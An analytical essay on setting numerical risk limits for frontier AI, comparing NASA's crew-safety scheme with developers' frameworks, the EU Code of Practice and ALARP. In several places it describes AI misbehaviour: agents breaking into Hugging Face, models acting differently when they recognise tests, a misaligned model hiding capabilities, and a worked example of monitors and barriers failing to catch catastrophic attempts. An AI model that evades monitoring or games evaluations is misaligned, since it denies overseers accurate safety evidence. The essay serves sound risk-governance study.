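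Anthropic describes these reports as quantifying risk, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) gives its conclusions in words in the headings. Expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000, a 50-fold difference.

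Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for improvement. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress against them. The goals concern work on safeguards, such as launching ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic said in April 2026 it had done. They do not specify a lower level of risk for the company to reach.

The policy also contains something close to the British expectation that operators follow good practice. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it. The promise does not cover improvements that no competitor has made, and Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to keep it.

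OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must also meet this standard during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

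The framework sets a threshold for the severity of harm (thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not for its likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 0% for stating a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because it gave no probability for any specific risk.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra approached the Critical level. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star"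 and doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. During research, the company isolates models from outside systems, and its frontier training runs have no live internet access. It then tests and monitors models that its staff use, and adds protections against misuse before public release. A central system can stop model output from a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a measurable requirement for a safeguard, but it limits response time rather than the probability of harm.

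Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also relies on capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the company's assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" and that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, Google added a second set of levels, called tracked capability levels, in certain domains. These give Google more points at which to act but, unlike NASA's goal, do not set a stricter limit on risk.

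### The European Code of Practice

The EU goes further than the Seoul commitments, because its AI Act is binding on developers of the most capable models. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a separate commitment in the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to specify acceptance criteria for systemic risks, determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to develop, sell or use it.

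Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a signatory normally defines a series of risk tiers for each systemic risk and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the tiers must be measurable. The signatory has to define them in terms of model capabilities and may add estimates of risk. It can therefore comply by setting only capability thresholds, and the Code doesn't specify what probability of harm would be too high.

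The measure requires a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after its assessment, the assessment missed something, or the safeguards fail. This margin covers much of what NASA's margin for unknown and underappreciated risks covers, but the Code gives no figure or formula for its size. A company can therefore say it has left a margin whether it stops slightly or far short of its threshold.

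The Code has no ALARP duty, though one of its principles partly resembles one. In *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art in managing systemic risks. They may use something less advanced if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard for methods and safeguards applies whatever the estimated risk, but it doesn't require signatories to consider whether a further improvement would be worth its cost.

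The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering a recall.

In the United States, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that sets a severity threshold for blocking AI models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those figures define a catastrophe, but a complete risk limit would also need a probability.

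### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first and use it to set capability thresholds rather than replace them. The company builds a risk model that describes how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. The company then looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

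In an invented example, a company decides that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. Its analysts expect 20 criminal groups to attempt such an attack each year. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without the model and a 1 in 2,000 chance with it. The company can build safeguards that keep 90% of the groups from using the model. The table shows the approximate results, and how they change if there are really 100 groups.

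| | 20 groups | 100 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of an attack without the model | 0.2% | 1% |
| With the model and no safeguards | 1% | 5% |
| With safeguards that stop 90% of groups | 0.28% | 1.4% |
| Increase caused by the model, with safeguards | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |
| Share of groups that safeguards must stop to meet the limit | 87.5% | 97.5% |

If there are 20 groups, the company can set a capability threshold where a model makes an attacker five times as likely to succeed. Any model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards that stop at least 87.5% of groups. Engineers can test both more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But if there are 100 groups, a model that passes both tests can still exceed the risk limit fourfold.

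*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) turns this approach into a general method. A developer sets a risk tolerance and translates it into "key risk indicators", which measure how dangerous a model is, and "key control indicators", which are targets for its safeguards. In the example, the fivefold increase would be a risk indicator and the 87.5% a control indicator. The paper found that no developer explicitly set a tolerance in this way. Companies' choice of safeguards implied a tolerance, but outsiders usually could not tell what it was.

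The framework's long-term goal is for developers to express the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. This product is the same for a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths, since both come to one expected death. A society that especially fears the larger disaster would need separate limits for different levels of severity. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries more commonly use several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths.

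A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Deepika Raman, took a less mathematical approach in 2025. It recommended thresholds for intolerable risk in eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and economic disruption. The group advised companies to set usable thresholds now instead of waiting for perfect ones.

### ALARP for AI

Koessler and colleagues also describe how a developer could use two risk thresholds with an ALARP duty between them, as in the British triangle. They present this as an option and suggest no figures. They note that ALARP may encourage continuous efforts to reduce risk, but that critics find it vague, too cautious and bad for innovation.

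*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP for a different reason. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and so would the product of probability and severity. No model could then pass an ordinary risk assessment. Under ALARP, the developer could still deploy the model if reducing the risk any further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

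This doesn't remove the infinity, though. If extinction is infinitely bad, reducing its probability by one in a trillion is worth any finite cost, so no precaution is ever grossly disproportionate and the developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever. ALARP works here only if somebody first puts a finite value on the worst outcome, and then ordinary risk assessment works too. The better argument for ALARP in AI comes from British industry, where the reasoning is that a company that only has to meet a fixed limit has little reason to improve once it has met it.

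### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical limits argue that society's real concern is harm, and that a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Risk limits also express dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can see whether it is neglecting one of them. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would provide this benefit even without limits. Because a risk limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it won't go out of date when better ones appear.

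A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to decide afterwards that its risk is acceptable. Setting a limit in advance makes this harder and links the risk estimate to a decision. But as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. Someone independent therefore needs to check the calculation.

The main objection to a precise limit is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. Historical data are scarce, models change quickly, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in far more ways than a machine with one job. OpenAI has similar doubts about safety cases because it expects complex new behavior to emerge at each level of capability. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. On this view, a precise limit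 would give false confidence, while a requirement for a strong argument can adapt as knowledge improves.

Opponents also point out that a number hides value judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. This is a good reason for companies not to set the number on their own, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set it. It is a weaker reason for having no number, because a company makes these judgments, written down or not, whenever it releases a model.

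The collective action problem that Anthropic raises is an objection to any promise to stop unilaterally, whether the limit is a number or a verbal standard, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing a figure. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. It could also state the limit it thinks the industry should meet and admit when its own models exceed it.

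A limit on each company's added risk would not be enough by itself. If ten companies each added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, each could call its own contribution small, but their combined risk would be about 1 in 100 a year.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions and help to set capability thresholds, but not determine either until estimates improve. This is sensible, though it doesn't avoid the problem of poor estimates. In the invented example, a wrong guess about the number of criminal groups led to a capability threshold whose safeguards were too weak, and nobody testing the model would have noticed. However, using risk thresholds in this way lets outsiders examine the guess before a finished model is waiting for release.

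*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unresolved problems in both setting risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk. The review, led from the University of Oxford, finds that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models, and that some emerging safety practices may undermine established methods. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A probabilistic risk assessment begins with such a list, so an estimate of a model's total risk would currently leave out an unknown number of scenarios.

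## Testing the NASA scheme on AI risk

In its documents, NASA mostly takes for granted the conditions under which its scheme works. For example, the crew has agreed to fly, and the vehicle changes little from one flight to the next. AI meets some of these conditions better than others, so a regulator might reasonably adopt only part of the scheme. Published work on AI risk limits usually draws comparisons with nuclear power and aviation, so the comparisons with NASA here are inferences unless a source is cited.

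### The threshold: who accepted the risk?

NASA can tolerate a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew because the limit covers a defined trip by a few trained people who know the danger and can refuse to go. A general-purpose AI model has no single mission, and it could contribute to the deaths of people who have never used it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it can be unclear what downstream effects a frontier system will have, or who will bear them.

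American launch rules already set separate risk limits for volunteers and everyone else. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online forum post that collects safety limits from many fields, lists one limit for the staff who run a launch and another for the public. The table compares these with NASA's figure for crews and with Ziosi and colleagues' limits for nuclear power and aviation.

| People at risk | Limit | What it covers |
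| --- | --- | --- |
| Crew of a station mission | 1 in 270 | Loss of the crew, per mission |
| Most endangered member of a launch's operations staff | 1 in 100,000 | Risk per launch |
| Most endangered member of the public | 1 in 1 million | Risk per launch |
| People exposed to a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Death, per plant-year |
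| People aboard an American airliner | 1 in 1 billion | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing, per flight-hour |

The same rocket may therefore expose its crew to a risk thousands of times higher than the one it may impose on a bystander. Consent explains only part of the variation in limits, since airline passengers choose to fly and still get the strictest limit in the table. The limits also depend on what engineers can achieve. Governments disagree too, and France's limit for reactor core damage is ten times stricter than America's. Because limits vary in these ways, a regulator could not simply look up the right figure for AI.

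A limit on individual risk would not be enough anyway, because a disaster can be enormous and still unlikely to kill any particular person. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million of the world's 8 billion people at random had a 1 in 125 chance of happening each year. Each person's risk of dying in it would be 1 in a million a year, low enough for HSE to call broadly acceptable, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. A threshold for AI would therefore also need a limit on large accidents. HSE proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a single industrial site where 50 or more people could die, and the imagined disaster is 40 times as likely as that.

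The lack of a defined mission is easier to deal with. In its handbook, NASA suggests that the minimum for a system without a defined mission could apply to a particular function or capability. It also asks for separate safety arguments when uses differ significantly, as a shuttle flight to repair the Hubble telescope differed from one to the space station. A developer could make one safety argument for letting its staff use a model and another for giving the model control of customers' computers.

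Consent is harder to replace. A public authority decides on behalf of a nuclear plant's neighbours without asking each of them for permission. Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that governments commonly set the acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds for AI. A company that set its own thresholds would be accepting risk for people who don't work for it and didn't elect it.

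### The goal: learning from one model to the next

NASA tolerates more risk at first because it expects to learn. This works best when one design flies many times, and NASA notes that there is less chance to improve a spacecraft that flies once and never returns. AI models get far more use than any spacecraft, but developers replace them within months with more capable models.

Suppose a developer's fixes halve a model's yearly risk of some serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 over six months, and the next model's greater capability doubles it back to 1 in 1,000. If this pattern repeated, the developer could truthfully report that every model became safer after release, yet never get closer to a goal of 1 in 5,000. The old model's record would also be weak evidence of the new model's safety. One sample safety-case claim in NASA's handbook is that any changes to a proven design are small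 enough that engineers still know how the system performs. A developer could rarely justify that claim for a much more capable model.

Developers can still learn from near misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company saw new types of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, paused access to the model, and used the failures to build new tests. NASA similarly recommends that spacecraft engineers treat an anomaly as a possible early sign of an accident and deal with it before it recurs with worse results.

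But this kind of learning depends on surviving the first failure. NASA lost two shuttle crews and changed the shuttle after each accident, whereas nobody could fix a model after a catastrophe from which humanity did not recover. For a risk like that, the strictest limit has to apply from the first day, instead of starting loose and being tightened later.

Even with less extreme risks, waiting for accidents is a poor policy. Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries got formal safety limits only after a disaster. The United States, for instance, introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after a series of dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

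A goal for AI would probably work better if it applied to everything a developer released and had a deadline. For example, a company might have to halve the yearly rate of some harm across all its models by the end of 2028, whatever it released in the meantime. European transport regulators use a related rule, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues, who describe the rule, warn about applying such comparisons to AI. Developers measure new models against different baselines, including their own last model and their competitors' models, so the total risk can rise unnoticed. If each release could be 10% riskier than the last, eight releases would more than double the risk, so the baseline has to stay fixed.

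### The margin: could anyone show 1 in 100,000?

NASA's margin is based on a thorough analysis of the known risks and a record of how much such analyses have underestimated the risk before, neither of which exists for AI. Even so, the method would be demanding. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a company's models cause a catastrophe. With a safety performance factor of 10, the known risks must total no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, leaving nine-tenths of the tolerated risk as margin.

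Frontier AI is a new technology, and competition puts its developers under time pressure. Both conditions point to the handbook's larger factors, but it's unclear whether 10 is right. NASA reserves that factor for programs with extreme time pressure, highly hierarchical management, and cost or schedule prioritized well above safety. AI companies may differ on these, and outsiders can't easily check them. A factor of 5 would put the limit on known risk at 1 in 50,000.

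Strictly, the handbook supports neither figure without a thorough analysis of the known risks.

A safe record could not show that the limit was met, because demonstrating a yearly risk no higher than 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe. Analysts would have to calculate the risk from the probabilities of separate failures, as NASA does. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of attempting something catastrophic, a monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and the barriers around the model fail to stop 1 in 100 of the attempts that get past the monitor. Multiplying these probabilities gives a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Engineers could test part of this estimate. If the monitor caught 299 staged attempts in a row, they could be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1 in 100.

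The calculation assumes that the monitor and the barriers fail independently. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw defeats both would raise the total to about 1 in 9,100, which breaks even the regulator's overall limit. The staged attempts also have to resemble real ones, and evidence from 2026 suggests that this is a lot to ask:

- METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and found that the measurement depended heavily on how METR identified and treated certain results.
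- OpenAI's tests missed the failures that its staff later saw in the long-running model.
- Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of evaluation among the limits of testing only the finished model. It adds that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

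NASA counts a lack of testing under "as-flown" conditions as a common cause of missed risk. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test did not take place under as-flown conditions.

Present evaluations therefore cannot show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, or even 1 in 10,000, but they can show that it fails to. If the monitor missed 5 of 20 staged attempts, the estimate of the known risk alone would be about 1 in 4,000, which is above both limits.

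A margin would be more useful on quantities that engineers can measure. In the earlier example of criminal groups attempting cyberattacks, safeguards had to stop 87.5% of 20 groups to keep the added risk within the company's limit. Dividing that limit by 5 would raise the requirement to 97.5%, which would keep the added risk within the original limit even if there were 100 groups. The factor of 5 is still a judgement, but anyone can see how much it raises the requirement and how large an error it covers.

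### ASARP: what is practicable in a race?

ASARP probably transfers best to AI, because engineers can often tell which of two designs is safer without knowing how safe either one is. A developer can compare a model with and without an extra monitor, or a general release with a trial for a small group. Like ASARP, the ALARP duty in American dam safety guidelines covers low risks as well as high ones. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* quotes the guidelines' wording, under which ALARP applies "anywhere on the risk portrayal chart".

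When a safeguard is expensive, though, the size of the risk matters. Suppose $50 million would halve the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. If that chance is 1 in 100, the safeguard costs $10 million for each expected death it prevents. If the chance is 1 in a million, it costs $100 billion. A manager who could not tell which chance was closer to the truth would not know whether the sacrifice was disproportionate, a problem that cheap safeguards largely avoid. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions about AI.

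Competition creates another difficulty, because what is practicable for an AI developer depends on its rivals as well as its own budget and schedule. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and delays a model by a month, during which the developer expects to lose $1 billion in sales to competitors. The developer could call the safeguard disproportionate, and each of its rivals could do so for the same reason. If they all had to add the safeguard, most of the $1 billion loss would disappear. Whoever judges the case should therefore count the costs as if every developer had to add it.

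ASARP also needs to be paired with a minimum level of safety, because the safest practicable version of a model may still be too dangerous to release. NASA would call such a model an inherently unsafe type of system, but applying that label requires first deciding how much risk is too much.

### Who would do NASA's job?

At NASA, the provider argues that a vehicle is safe enough and the acquirer decides whether to accept the risk. According to NASA's handbook, the acquirer's evaluators can formally request more information, repeat key calculations or build simple models of their own. If the two sides still disagree, the acquirer decides. The evaluators should be independent of the acquirer's decision-maker, to limit political influence.

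In 2026, AI developers began to give outsiders a role somewhat like that of the evaluators in NASA's scheme. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR examine their most capable internal models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR also wrote an updated review, which anticipated revisions to Anthropic's public report. A NASA provider and evaluator would go through a similar exchange.

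OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside groups that will work within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behavior such as deception.

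These arrangements are more open than some earlier ones. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, but METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the new arrangements still appear to fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint, but considers the assessors credible and notes that no one forced OpenAI to invite them.

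A NASA contractor, by contrast, cannot choose whether to face an evaluation.

| Task | NASA's scheme | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the minimum level of safety | NASA | Mostly the developer |
| Argue that the system is safe enough | Provider | Developer |
| Check the argument | Evaluators working for NASA | Outside assessors, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Settle remaining doubts and accept the risk | NASA | Mostly the developer |

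The word "mostly" allows for governments' existing powers, such as the European Commission's power to order a recall.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, much as NASA's evaluators do. It also warns that the assessors' work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. NASA's evaluators cannot bind the decision-maker either, but they report to an organisation that can reject the vehicle.

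A government that buys AI for its own use could already act as an acquirer in this sense. For models that companies release to the public, nuclear licensing is a better precedent. Behrens and Özcan explain that an operator needs a licence from the national regulator to build, run or decommission a plant. A regulator would also avoid one of NASA's weaknesses, which is that the agency judges vehicles it badly wants to fly.

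### The case for adopting the whole scheme

NASA's scheme would make a company state in advance how much risk it would tolerate and leave room for risks its analysts had missed. Under ASARP, the company would have to keep reducing risk even after its model met the threshold. The threshold would stop the company from using ASARP to justify releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that making it safer would cost too much.

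NASA's risk estimates for commercial crew vehicles were uncertain, but its safety requirement still led both companies to add shielding against debris. A developer might similarly use a rough estimate of AI risk to identify which scenario deserves the most attention.

A published limit would also let people compare the risk with other dangers. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. A company that had to publish its own figure would have to defend the difference between that figure and those limits.

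### The case against

A risk limit can give false confidence. Even *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which favors great caution, opposes regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities". In the example of the invented monitor, a company could easily produce one. If its analysts put the chance of a shared flaw at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimated total risk falls from about 1 in 9,100 to about 1 in 91,000, although the model has not changed.

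Failure rates are also less reliable for AI than for spacecraft parts, because criminals change their methods when a safeguard blocks them and a misaligned model might hide what it can do. A rate from last month's tests may already be wrong. Wrongly passing a model could also do far more harm than wrongly passing a spacecraft. Starliner had no one aboard when it nearly failed disastrously, four months after it passed, but a comparable mistake about a frontier model could harm people all over the world.

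For catastrophic risks, these objections outweigh the case for using a probability as the threshold for approval. They are much weaker against ASARP, or against using rough estimates to compare safeguards. Like NASA, a regulator could also treat a high risk estimate as a reason to stop without treating a low one as permission to proceed.

### A version for harms that people can count

The scheme suits AI much better when a harm is frequent, limited and easy to trace. Industry already has limits of this kind in the international standard IEC 61508, which *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* includes. The standard grades electronic safety systems that rarely have to act by how often they fail when needed. Systems in the lowest grade may fail at most 1 in 10 times, and those in the highest at most 1 in 10,000.

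Take an AI agent that works on customers' files and occasionally deletes one that it should have kept. With invented figures, the four parts might look like this:

- **Threshold:** at release, no more than 1 task in 10,000 ends in a wrongful deletion.
- **Goal:** within a year, the rate falls to 1 in 100,000, for this model or any that replaces it.
- **Margin:** a factor of 3 allows for faults that the tests miss, so the rate in tests must be no higher than 1 in 30,000.
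- **ASARP:** the developer adds any further safeguard whose cost is not disproportionate, such as keeping a backup of each deleted file for a month.

To pass the test with 95% confidence, the agent would have to complete about 90,000 tasks without a wrongful deletion, which an automated test could feasibly do. If customers then ran a million tasks a day, the threshold would allow about 100 wrongful deletions daily, and one day's reports would show whether the agent met the threshold. NASA would need hundreds of flights for a similar check.

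The count would also improve the margin. If the tests had predicted 1 in 30,000 and customers experienced 1 in 5,000, the true factor would be 6, and the developer should use at least that for its next model. After several releases, the industry would have a direct record of how much risk its tests miss, whereas NASA had to reconstruct its record from old rockets and two shuttle accidents.

An independent party would have to check the count, because a developer could meet its limit by narrowing the definition of a wrongful deletion. The factor would also apply only to the kind of harm it was calculated from. If a developer knew that its tests missed five-sixths of wrongful deletions, it still wouldn't know what share of the routes to a catastrophe those tests missed.
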